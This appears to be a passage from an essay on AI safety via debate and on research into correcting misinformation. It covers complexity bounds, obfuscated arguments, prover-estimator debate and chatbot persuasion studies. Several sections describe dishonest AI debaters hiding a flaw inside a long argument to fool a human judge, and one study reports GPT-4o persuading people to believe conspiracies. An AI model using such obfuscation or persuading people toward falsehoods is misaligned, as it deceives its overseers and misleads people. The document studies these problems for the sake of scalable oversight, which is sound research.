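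Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025), in *Refereed Learning*, use the one-flaw rule to reduce the number of experiments needed. In their example, a researcher wants to know which of two models better predicts how proteins interact, but checking any prediction means making the proteins and imaging them. In the simplest version of their method, two rival parties report the results for a sample of cases. If they disagree anywhere, the researcher tests one disputed case and accepts all the other results from whichever party was right about it.

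Counts and machine states are precise, but in ordinary language a dishonest debater can avoid committing to anything. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues say that for debate to work, the honest debater must be able to focus on the flawed part of an argument, and the judge must decide on that part alone. This often failed in their early free-text debates because the dishonest debater ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. The researchers therefore had the debaters choose one disputed claim as the topic of the next round, and whoever won the last round won the whole debate.

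In 2018, the evidence for the central claim came from informal games, apart from a small experiment with images of digits. Two people who could see a photograph argued over whether it showed a cat or a dog, and the judge saw only the pixels they chose to reveal, at most one each. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice, who is honest, says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and they go on until one pixel can settle the dispute.

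OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the debate proposal, *AI safety via debate*, reports that the honest player tended to win when people played the game. But the players usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar. According to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a judge could ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, since people struggle to lie fluently when rushed. An AI system might not, so these games are weak evidence about AI debaters.

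### What a weak judge could settle

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, to work out how hard a question debate could settle in principle. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

Working alone, this judge can answer the questions in a class called P. If one AI system can show it a solution to check, it can also settle the questions in the class NP. Cook's primes are an example, since the judge cannot find them but can check them with one division. If a second system can reply, the judge can settle questions such as whether a game has a move that no reply can beat. Each further turn adds another level of questions the judge can settle.

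A debate whose number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win at Go with a cap on the number of moves. A program could explore every line of play, reusing the same memory for each, but it would take an astronomically long time. Two perfect debaters can settle the question by playing one game, while the judge checks that the moves are legal and counts the score.

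Under the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for whom the best play on both sides gives the right answer. Li and colleagues point out that the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier already appeared in 1981 work on theoretical computers. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and do not expect any trainable system to solve everything in PSPACE. They take it as a sign that the judge's weakness need not limit the answers.

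The theorem depends heavily on the judge trusting any claim that goes unchallenged. In the debate about primes, the judge never counts the primes in the lower half and accepts Alice's figure of 97 only because Bob did not dispute it. If both debaters wanted the judge to believe 173, neither would object. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on the proposal, calls it strange for a human judge to take claims about huge computations as true until somebody disproves them, and to assume that at least one debater is honest. The essay favors a judge who weighs each claim on its merits, but acknowledges that such a judge could be sure of settling only the problems in NP, which complexity theorists believe to be a much smaller class than PSPACE.

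The essay also considers how much harder lying must be than refutation. It proposes a different scoring system, in which a debater gains one point for a reply that seems decisive and loses two when the opponent's next reply seems decisive. Exposing a lie is then worthwhile only if the refutation is about twice as likely to succeed as it is to meet a convincing false answer. Some lies are easier than others, so a general argument for honesty would have to hold even for the easiest lie and the hardest refutation. The factor of two is specific to this scoring system, but a small average advantage for the truth would probably not be enough under others either, because a debater who wants to win will look for the easiest lie.

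### Arguing that the limit is too short

Some questions need a longer argument than the debate allows. Irving and colleagues would let a debater say so, and would have the judge reward the debater for defending that claim successfully.

Suppose the question is who wins a certain game, and the debate is limited to 100 moves. Alice says the game will last too long to tell. She and Bob then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled. Otherwise, Alice has shown that it couldn't.

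In the five-round feature debate about whether all ten features are 1, the honest debater could say that five rounds are too few. The opponent could refute this by revealing a 0, but there isn't one. The judge would then leave the question open rather than end up 97 per cent confident in a falsehood. Similarly, halving the 1,024 numbers eight times would leave four, 1,000 to 1,003, and a judge who can check only one number would have to stop there.

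It is hard to set a standard for when debaters may plead ignorance. Debate is useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues say that researchers could notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but might not notice if they did it too rarely. They also suggest asking the judge for an opinion after each statement. If the judge's opinion is still switching sides at the end, as in Kovařík and Carey's odd-or-even question, the debate isn't working.

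### How little the judge has to read

The 2018 theorem lets the judge read the whole debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how much of it the judge needs to read. They consider a function *f* that gives 0 or 1 for every input of *n* bits (0s or 1s). One debater argues that the value is 0 and the other that it is 1. The *debate query complexity* of *f* is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that the judge must be able to read for the honest debater to be able to win every time. The judge can use the bits already read to choose the next one. The transcript can be as long as the debaters like, so this measures how much the judge reads, not how much the debaters write.

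The main proof uses circuits. A circuit computes a function through a series of gates, each of which turns two bits into one. An AND gate gives 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate gives 1 if at least one is. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Suppose a circuit has four inputs and three gates. The first gate takes the AND of the first two inputs, the second takes the AND of the last two, and the third takes the OR of those results. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and 1, the gates give 1, 0 and 1, so the answer is 1.

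Alice claims that the answer is 0, and she has to write down the value of every gate. If she writes 0, 0, 0, Bob points to the first gate, because the AND of 1 and 1 is not 0. If she writes 1, 0, 0, he points to the third, because the OR of 1 and 0 is not 0. If she writes the true values, he points to the last one, which contradicts her claim.

This works for a circuit of any size. The first false value Alice writes, going from the inputs to the output, is for a gate whose two inputs are correct, so it doesn't follow from them and Bob can point to it. If her answer and all her values are correct, any gate Bob chooses will pass the check. The judge reads the gate number Bob sends and three values, which are the one Alice wrote for that gate and the gate's two inputs. Numbering the gates in a circuit of size *s* takes about log₂ *s* bits, so the debate query complexity is at most log₂ *s* +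 3.

If a circuit has 2²⁰ gates, or just over a million, numbering them takes 20 bits. The judge therefore reads 23 bits of a transcript more than a million bits long. The bound doesn't help with the three-gate circuit, because the judge could simply read the four inputs, but each doubling of the circuit adds only one bit of reading. With 2⁴⁰ gates, about a trillion, the judge reads 43 bits, while Alice writes roughly 137 gigabytes.

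Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this cross-examination. It takes fewer turns than halving but produces a longer transcript. In the dispute over 1,024 numbers, Alice could use one long turn to write a running total after every number, and Bob could use one short turn to point to 1,003, where her total rises from 168 to 169. The judge reads Bob's pointer and two of the 1,024 totals, then checks whether 1,003 is prime. With halving, Alice writes only 21 counts, but the judge needs to follow each split. For a million numbers, she would have to write about a million running totals, or 41 counts with halving. A limit on the transcript's length would therefore rule out the running totals but allow halving, while a limit on the number of turns would rule out halving but allow the running totals.

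In their broadest result, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the problems an efficient debate can decide are exactly those with a debate query complexity of O(log *n*), meaning that the amount the judge reads grows no faster than a fixed multiple of the logarithm of the input's length. These problems make up PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE except that the judge may also use a fixed sheet of advice for each input length.

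The proof that such problems need so little reading starts from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. After the debate ends, Alice writes out every step of the calculation the judge would use to reach a verdict, and Bob points to an error in it. The judge checks only that step. Conversely, a judge who reads only *ℓ* bits can look at fewer than 2^*ℓ* different places across all possible debates. The debaters can leave out any round the judge would never look at, which makes the debate short enough for the problem to fall within PSPACE/poly.

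The same counting argument gives a minimum. If the answer can depend on any of a million input bits, the judge must be able to reach all of them, which requires reading about 20 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem, but that figure is the minimum. Their upper bound can be a few times larger. For example, it is 63 bits if the judge's calculation needs a circuit of *n*³ gates. Letting the judge choose bits at random barely helps, since a judge who may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

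Human judges do not read arguments as individual bits, and they have no circuit diagram showing which two statements a third depends on, so they may also have to read the surrounding argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models would need as little reading as the theory predicts.

They also assume all-powerful debaters, as the 2018 theorem does, so they don't count the computation needed to find an error. Debaters with limited computing power may know that an answer is wrong and be unable to say where. A debate over how many primes lie below 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits, would take 200 rounds if each round halved the range, and a patient judge could follow it in a day. But the best counting method that Irving and colleagues mention would need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A computer performing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000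 years, and until it finished, Bob could not tell which half of Alice's count was false.

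## The case that short corrections can work

In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theory, a judge can settle a dispute over a million gates by reading 23 bits, because the debaters have already found the gate that matters. Someone who reads online that Nero fiddled has no debaters to do this. Psychologists have run many experiments on what changes such readers' minds, and some results suggest that a correction's content matters more than its length, and that the necessary content often fits in a sentence.

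### The denial, the reason and the alternative

A correction can deny a claim, explain why it is false, and say what is true instead. One sentence can do all three for the myth about Nero: "Nero did not fiddle while Rome burned: Rome had no fiddles, and he was at Antium when the fire began." At 101 characters, it would have fitted in a tweet even when Twitter's limit was 140.

Chan, Jones and Albarracín explain in *Countering False Beliefs* (2017) why a denial alone may fail. People build a mental model of what caused an event. If a correction removes a cause without replacing it, the model has a gap, and people are often unwilling to give up the discredited cause. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many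 participants still blamed the paint, but fewer did so if they also read that there was evidence of arson, which takes only five words to say.

Readers also think of their own reasons to believe a claim. Chan and her co-authors describe a 2014 experiment in which people read about a scientific finding and then learned that the journal had retracted the paper. They still believed the finding more than a control group did, apparently because they had come up with explanations for why it would be true. The retraction gave them no reason to doubt those explanations.

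climatechange.ie's *The Debunking Handbook 2020* (2020) turns this research into a recipe: state the fact, then the myth, then the fallacy behind the myth, then the fact again. The order seems to matter little. Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021), in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, ran four experiments on whether a correction should start with the myth or the fact, or leave one of them out. The formats worked about equally well as long as the main ingredients were there, although in one experiment starting with the myth had an advantage after a delay.

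Tone and source seem to matter little too. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that rude corrections worked as well as polite ones, and that corrections from an algorithm worked as well as those from another user. But it also says that debunking works best with a detailed reason, which could require a longer correction.

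### How much a correction changes

The main evidence for detail in corrections comes from *Debunking* (2017), a meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues that combined 52 samples with 6,878 participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation* says the samples came from 20 experiments in eight research reports. The experiments used false news on topics such as robberies, a warehouse fire and the "death panels" supposedly in an American health law.

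Meta-analyses usually express effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Presenting the misinformation had an effect of 2.41 to 3.08, and correcting it had one of 1.14 to 1.33. With a *d* of 1.14, the average corrected reader believes the claim less than about 87 per cent of uncorrected readers do. But corrected readers still differed by 0.75 to 1.06 from people who had never seen the misinformation.

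Across the experiments analyzed, more detailed corrections had larger effects. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers, concluded that simply calling something false or "providing a brief explanation" is largely ineffective. Her conclusion is hard to reconcile with the case for short corrections, but detailed corrections also went with *more* persistent misinformation, which surprised the researchers. One possible explanation is that experimenters wrote detailed corrections for the more convincing falsehoods. Those falsehoods would have changed beliefs more, so a correction could undo more of the change and still leave more of it in place. The correlation across experiments therefore doesn't show whether a longer correction of the same falsehood would have worked better.

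The analysis also found that corrections worked better when readers were likely to think of counterarguments themselves, and worse when they had come up with reasons to believe the misinformation. A short correction could therefore work well if it prompts readers to come up with some of the counterarguments.

For claims about science, the effects are much smaller. *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2025) gives a correction effect of 0.39, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.28 to 0.50. With an effect of that size, the average corrected reader believes the claim less than about 65 per cent of uncorrected readers do. People often have opinions about vaccines or the climate before an experiment starts, but are unlikely to have any about a warehouse fire they have just read about.

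The figure comes from a meta-analysis that the two had published in 2023. Its headline result was a "debunking effect" of 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which some later papers cited as evidence that correcting science misinformation does not work. Lucy Butler and colleagues objected that the analysis pooled two different effects: how much a correction lowers belief in a false claim, and how much of the misinformation's effect remains afterwards. Suppose that, on a ten-point scale, people rate a false claim at 3 if they have seen nothing, 8 if they have read the misinformation, and 5 if they have also read a correction. If the standard deviation is 2, the correction effect is 1.5 and the remaining misinformation effect is 1.0. The 2023 analysis counted the second effect as negative and pooled it with the first, which here gives an average of 0.25. The correction removed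 three fifths of the belief that the misinformation had added, but its score is close to zero because a correction that undoes half the damage scores zero on this measure.

Chan and Albarracín defend the pooling, partly because only 28 per cent of the experiments measured both effects, but they agree that corrections have some effect. They also found signs that researchers leave studies of ineffective corrections unpublished. If so, the true effect is probably smaller than 0.39.

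### Short and long corrections of the same claim

*The effectiveness of short-format refutational fact-checks* (Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments that compared different corrections of the same false claims. Some participants saw the claims with a tag saying they were false, and others saw refutations of up to 140 characters that gave a reason. The tags alone reduced belief. The refutations reduced it no more than the tags did after one day, but they reduced it more after a week. Readers may forget within a week which claims were tagged but still remember the reason a claim was false.

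This is probably the best evidence that a short correction can be enough, since 140 characters were enough to include a reason, and the reason made the effect last longer. But it does not show that 140 characters work as well as a page. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* concludes from other research that long refutations appear to be more effective than one-sentence ones. It also repeats the advice that an alternative explanation should be as complex as the misinformation it replaces. By that standard, a sentence is enough to correct the story about Nero's fiddle, but probably not Prasad's statistic on raw milk.

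Some writers have gone further and warned that long corrections do harm. Skeptical Science, a website about climate myths, advised that three arguments against a myth reduce its influence more than twelve, which can reinforce it through what the site called the "overkill backfire effect". Ecker and other colleagues tested the idea in three experiments in *Refutations of equivocal claims* (2019). Four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did. Irrelevant counterarguments did not reduce belief, even though participants found them moderately persuasive, so the number of counterarguments alone did not explain the effect.

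Participants in an experiment have agreed to read what the researchers give them, but people scrolling through a website may leave after the first sentence. A correction with six good arguments doesn't help a reader who does that. The advice to be brief may therefore still be sound, even though the extra arguments seem harmless to people who read them.

A short correction also has to use some of its characters to restate the claim. Researchers used to worry that this repetition would make the falsehood more familiar and so more believable, especially to people who had never heard it. Ecker and colleagues tested this in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), with 1,718 participants in three experiments. In the first, people who had seen only the fact-check reasoned slightly more in line with the false claim a week later than people who had seen nothing. Their direct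 ratings of the claim showed no such effect, and the result for reasoning did not replicate in the second experiment. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated a 2017 study in which lists of myths and facts had seemed to increase belief in the myths, and found no such increase. A writer with 140 characters can therefore use some of them to say which claim is false.

### After the correction

The fading of a correction's effect is a more serious problem than backfiring. Scimex's *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly* summarises a study in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs about the pandemic, often most among the most misinformed people. The researchers found little evidence that this lasted. They suggest that the amount of news and misinformation about COVID-19 may have overwhelmed the effect of the fact-checks.

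*Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* (2026) surveyed people before and after an Olympic Games. In the second survey, 606 respondents rated the accuracy of claims they had seen fact-checked in the first, along with claims that were new to them. On a scale from 1 to 6, the fact-checked claims averaged 3.86 and the new ones 3.79, both above the midpoint. The difference is small enough to be chance, so the fact-checks had not backfired, but one would expect the fact-checked claims to score lower if the fact-checks were still working. Results varied a lot between claims, so some corrections may have lasted.

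Even the immediate effect can be small when the correction looks like an ordinary comment. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* reports an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. In Brazil and India, short corrections from other users slightly reduced belief in misinformation and willingness to share it, though often not by a statistically significant amount. In the United Kingdom, the effects were smaller still and not significant. Adding a link to a fact-check did not help. A link keeps the comment short, but readers learn nothing more from it unless they click through to the evidence.

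These results support a modest case for short corrections. A bare denial has some effect, and adding a one-sentence reason helps that effect last. Further arguments sometimes help, but the first reason may account for much of the benefit. Even then, the reader may believe the claim again a few months later.

### Late and missing replies

If a one-sentence correction can help, length should not stop many people from writing one. Yet most falsehoods on social media go uncorrected. In *This is Fake News*, Miyazaki, Uchiba and colleagues (2022) collected 10,190 tweets about COVID-19 that earlier research had labelled false, and another 333,470 that linked to unreliable websites. About 15 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second received at least one reply disputing them. Most had no replies. Of the labelled tweets that did get a reply, 69 per cent got at least one that disputed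 them, so those that went uncorrected usually had no replies at all.

The disputing replies also came later. Their median delay after the original tweet was 5 hours and 41 minutes, compared with 3 hours and 37 minutes for other replies. For quote tweets, in which a user shares a tweet and adds a comment, the median was about five and a half hours for those that disputed the tweet and about four hours for the rest.

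Miyazaki and colleagues think that debunking takes longer because it requires thought and research. That is plausible for some replies, but they also count insults as debunking, such as calling the tweet's author a liar, and those don't require two hours of research. Another possibility is that the author's followers, who tend to agree with the author, see a tweet first, and critics see it only after it has spread. In either case, disputing replies took about 1.6 times as long to arrive as others. This is far below Brandolini's factor of ten, but it measures only when replies arrived and leaves out everyone who gave up or never tried. The researchers used a language model to sort the replies, and it made some mistakes. They also treated every tweet that linked to an unreliable site as false.

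People may also stay silent to protect their reputations. Vithanage, Ransom and colleagues (2025), in *Social Correction on Social Media*, showed 20 posts, half of them false, to 150 students at an Australian university. The students were less likely to dispute a post they thought was false than to endorse one they thought was true. The researchers argue that the students expected other people to see a public correction as aggressive, and that a mistaken one would be embarrassing. The disputing comments were more reliable than the endorsing ones, as one would expect if people dispute a post only when they feel sure.

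This caution matters because volunteers do most of the correcting. Vithanage and colleagues cite a study of COVID-19 misinformation on Twitter in which ordinary users wrote 96 per cent of the corrections. A character limit is a minor obstacle for them compared with checking whether a post is false and contradicting someone in public.

### Conversations with a chatbot

A chatbot has no reputation to protect among the reader's friends, and it can look for relevant facts and write them up in seconds. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested one in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from OpenAI, then argued against that evidence in a three-round conversation. A control group discussed an unrelated topic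 with the model.

Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect was just as large two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

The conversations averaged about eight minutes, so one of the most durable effects in this research came from a correction much longer than a tweet. But unlike Bastiat, the model could get each person's reasons first and answer only those, instead of covering everything that believers in the theory might say.

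Follow-up experiments have tested which part of the conversation changed people's beliefs. In *Just the facts* (2025), Costello, Pennycook and Rand varied the model's instructions. The conversations stopped changing beliefs when the model had to persuade people without facts and evidence, while other changes to its approach made little difference. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some of their 955 participants that the model was a human expert. The conversations worked about as well for them as for the other participants, and a more human tone made no significant difference. The evidence in the replies therefore seems to matter more than who appears to be writing. This fits the earlier finding that a correction lasts better when it includes a reason, but it doesn't show how many of the eight minutes each person needed.

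A language model could write a rebuttal as long as Husser's 9,000 words in minutes, but someone reading 240 words a minute would need nearly 40 minutes to finish it. The same model could write another article like Prasad's in less time than the rebuttal took.

Language models can also argue for falsehoods in conversation. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had 2,724 Americans each talk with GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. A version without the usual safeguards increased belief as effectively as it reduced it, and the standard version gave similar results. Participants also rated the model more favourably when it argued for the conspiracy.

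A second conversation in which the model corrected its earlier claims reversed the new beliefs. The model also became much worse at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, so the truth has an advantage when both sides must stick to facts. But someone who wants to spread a falsehood has no reason to give the model that instruction.

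## When the honest debater cannot find the flaw

The corrections in those experiments could be short partly because the researchers already knew what was wrong with each claim. In an AI debate, too, someone has to find the error before a refutation can be short. The honest debater has to choose which branch of the argument to attack, and in the example of counting the primes below 2²⁰⁰, Bob had no practical way to choose.

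In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this difficulty also arises outside large calculations. In their trial debates between people, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. They called this the *obfuscated argument* problem. Both debaters know that the argument's conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

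### RSA-2048

The simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The debaters have to say whether it has any prime factors besides itself. A computer can quickly determine that it does, because some tests show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. Finding the factors is so much harder that a widely used kind of encryption depends on the difficulty.

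The honest debater argues that the number is composite because a test classifies it as composite. To defend the test, they claim that a certain lemma is true and that it implies the test is always right when it gives this result. The dishonest debater argues that the number has no factors, claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. They choose X so that the two claims seem equally likely.

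Strictly, the second claim should only cover numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of the two primes is below the square root, so exactly one of the claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but would have to narrow down the factor to say which, and so can only reply that one of the two claims must be wrong. The dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and what it implies.

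If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. After ten splits there are 1,024 ranges, and a debater who guesses every time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the range that contains the factor. Halving worked in the dispute over primes below 1,024 because Bob could count the primes in each half. Here, as with Cook's primes, the refutation would be short and easy to check but too hard to find, so raising the length limit would not help.

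Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring. If nobody has found a mistake in the proof, there probably isn't one, but nobody would expect to find the factor even if it existed. They worry more about arguments where the honest debater can't point to such a difference.

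### Sub-claims with even odds

The trial debates were about physics problems, including ones on icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied. In their recipe, the debater starts with an answer that may be false and looks for a related sub-claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both of these claims in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has gathered many false assumptions from which the answer follows easily.

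A version in formal logic shows how the error gets harder to find. Let F be the false answer and A any statement with even odds of being true. The debater arguing for F asserts both A and "if A, then F".

- If A is false, the first claim is false. The second is true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.
- If A is true, the first claim is true and the second is false.

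Whether A is true or false, exactly one of the two claims is false, and identifying it requires finding out whether A is true. The debater can split both claims again with new statements, giving four claims that each have a 25 per cent chance of being the false one. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims.

Logically, A could be the statement that the billionth decimal of pi is even. But the second claim would then be "if the billionth decimal of pi is even, the iceberg speeds up", and no judge would accept that. The recipe therefore requires sub-claims that an honest debater might make and that would support the answer if true. Finding them takes some skill, and Barnes has since said that the recipe may not work for arbitrary claims.

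### Why the judge cannot tell the difference

The judge of such a debate sees a complicated argument. One debater says the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it, and the other disagrees. Every step the judge checks will be correct if the argument is honest, but almost every step will also be correct if it is obfuscated. If only one of 1,024 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 100 of them at random will find no error about nine times in ten.

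A judge also can't identify the dishonest argument by its length or fragility, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. Barnes and Christiano drew up two honest arguments for comparison, and each had about 30 claims when less than half of it was written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over a bottom-level claim was whether it was about 100 per cent or 96 per cent likely to be true. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. Even a judge who was 99 per cent sure of each of 30 independent claims should be only 74 per cent sure that all of them are true.

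They trace the problem to a gap between knowing something and being able to argue for it. A physicist may be rightly confident of an answer after solving hundreds of similar problems. An argument for a layperson can't use the physicist's concepts, so it is much longer and has a different structure, and the physicist may be bad at finding errors in it. The physicist may feel that the opponent has set up the problem in a suspiciously messy way, but the judge can't check that feeling. A model that has learned from patterns in data could be in the same position.

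The 2018 theorem covered everything in PSPACE because it assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, one can essentially trust only what they could verify with their own resources. The corresponding complexity class is MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random choices and accept a small risk of error.

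The evidence comes from a small group of researchers and contractors. It shows that obfuscation is possible, but not how often it would win. Barnes later acknowledged that the honest debaters may have used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### Writing out every step

One reader of *Debate update* suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could look for unsupported passages in the other's. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved how much a rule of this kind can achieve in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

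In their basic protocol, cross-examination, Alice writes out every step and Bob points to an error. Some of the steps may now be questions for a human. The theorem also limits the debaters' work. If the computation takes *T* steps, the honest debater needs on the order of *T* log *T* steps, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*.

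Obfuscation fails here because every step is written out and Bob can check them all. A debater who wanted to show that RSA-2048 has no factors by ruling out every candidate would have to check about 10³⁰⁸ numbers. The honest debater would only have to write out the test and its proof.

The protocol can also handle questions that people disagree on. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and tells the AI to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice leaves one out and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at only that study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

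This version assumes that small errors don't build up too much. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most *K* times δ. The number of human judgements grows with the square of *K*, and the saving disappears once *K* reaches about the square root of *T*. A fixed number of judgements can still be large. With *K* equal to 1, the published protocol has the judge take roughly 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step. The researchers presumably picked the constants to make the proof easy, and their computer-checked version uses different ones.

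The main drawback is the length of the transcript. For software, Brown-Cohen and colleagues later wrote, a debater would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. A tight limit on the transcript would make that impossible. Some conclusions may have no argument that is both short enough to write and checkable by humans, and for those they left the problem of obfuscated arguments open.

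### Estimating where the flaw might be

Two years later, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the second debater's task, so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is. This gives a probability for each one.
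3. Alice picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low or too high.
4. The debate moves to that sub-claim. In the last round, a human judges the one that remains.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and loses points if she named the wrong one. She can also gain points in earlier rounds if Bob's new estimates don't fit his previous one, but later rounds count for more.

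Suppose Alice gives ten sub-claims, one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice picks one, says 90 per cent is too low, and a human checks it. Nine times in ten it is true and she gains 0.1, and once in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. The proof extends this to obfuscated arguments in general by showing that Bob, with computing power not too far above Alice's, can choose probabilities that on average she can't tell from the truth.

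A dishonest Bob can try the same thing against an honest argument. If Alice's conclusion depends on 1,000 steps, all of them true, Bob can say that exactly one is false and give each a 99.9 per cent chance of being true. Alice can then gain only 0.001 by challenging any one step, too little to make up for what she lost through Bob's false estimate of the main claim.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause only a small error in the main claim. If Alice has a stable argument and can answer every sub-claim correctly, she is guaranteed a minimum average reward whatever Bob does. Without a stable argument, she may lose even when she is telling the truth. An honest Bob can still beat a false claim on average, so they describe stability as necessary for the protocol to be useful but not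 for it to be safe.

The guarantee holds on average over a range of questions, not for each one. The bound on Bob's size includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. That factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and a 90-digit number for 99. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find him another way. Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If she is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

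Barnes replied in the comments on the announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She admired the technical work but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, since it doesn't solve the original examples. A judge could always avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated, but the original problem was to tell honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Her objection matters because others have begun to build on the result. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which outlines how one might argue that an AI system is safe, assumes a protocol free of obfuscated arguments, and the protocol it relies on needs stability.

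### Checking a majority

Li and colleagues keep the stability condition but have Bob test for it openly. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is more sensitive than the rules allow, Alice loses at once. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, using weights from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that one. After a set number of rounds, a human checks Alice's answer to the last sub-claim.

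In their example, a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it. If Alice says that 66 do, but the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of them. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance of finding an error, or slightly more than 1/4. If he checks ten different papers, the chance rises to about 96 per cent.

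If Alice says instead that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one. Ten checks would find the error only 20 per cent of the time, and Bob might have to check all 50.

The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. For the majority vote, 1/ρ is the chance that one random check finds an error when Alice has made only as many errors as she needs and spread them as thinly as possible.

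| What Alice says | Fewest errors that would overturn it | Chance that one check finds an error | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers support the claim, and a majority is enough | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 50 papers support it, and a majority is enough | 1 | 2% | 50 |
| All 99 steps of an argument hold, and all are necessary | 1 | 1% | 99 |

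With exactly two thirds of a very large number of papers, ρ is 4.

The general definition of ρ covers any rule for combining sub-claims. A liar randomly picks a set of answers that would change the conclusion if they were all reversed, choosing the probabilities to minimize the highest chance that any one answer is wrong. That minimum is 1/ρ. Bob can weight his choice of answer so that he finds a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ, whichever set the liar picked. He can calculate the weights without knowing whether any answer is wrong. The same ρ also measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

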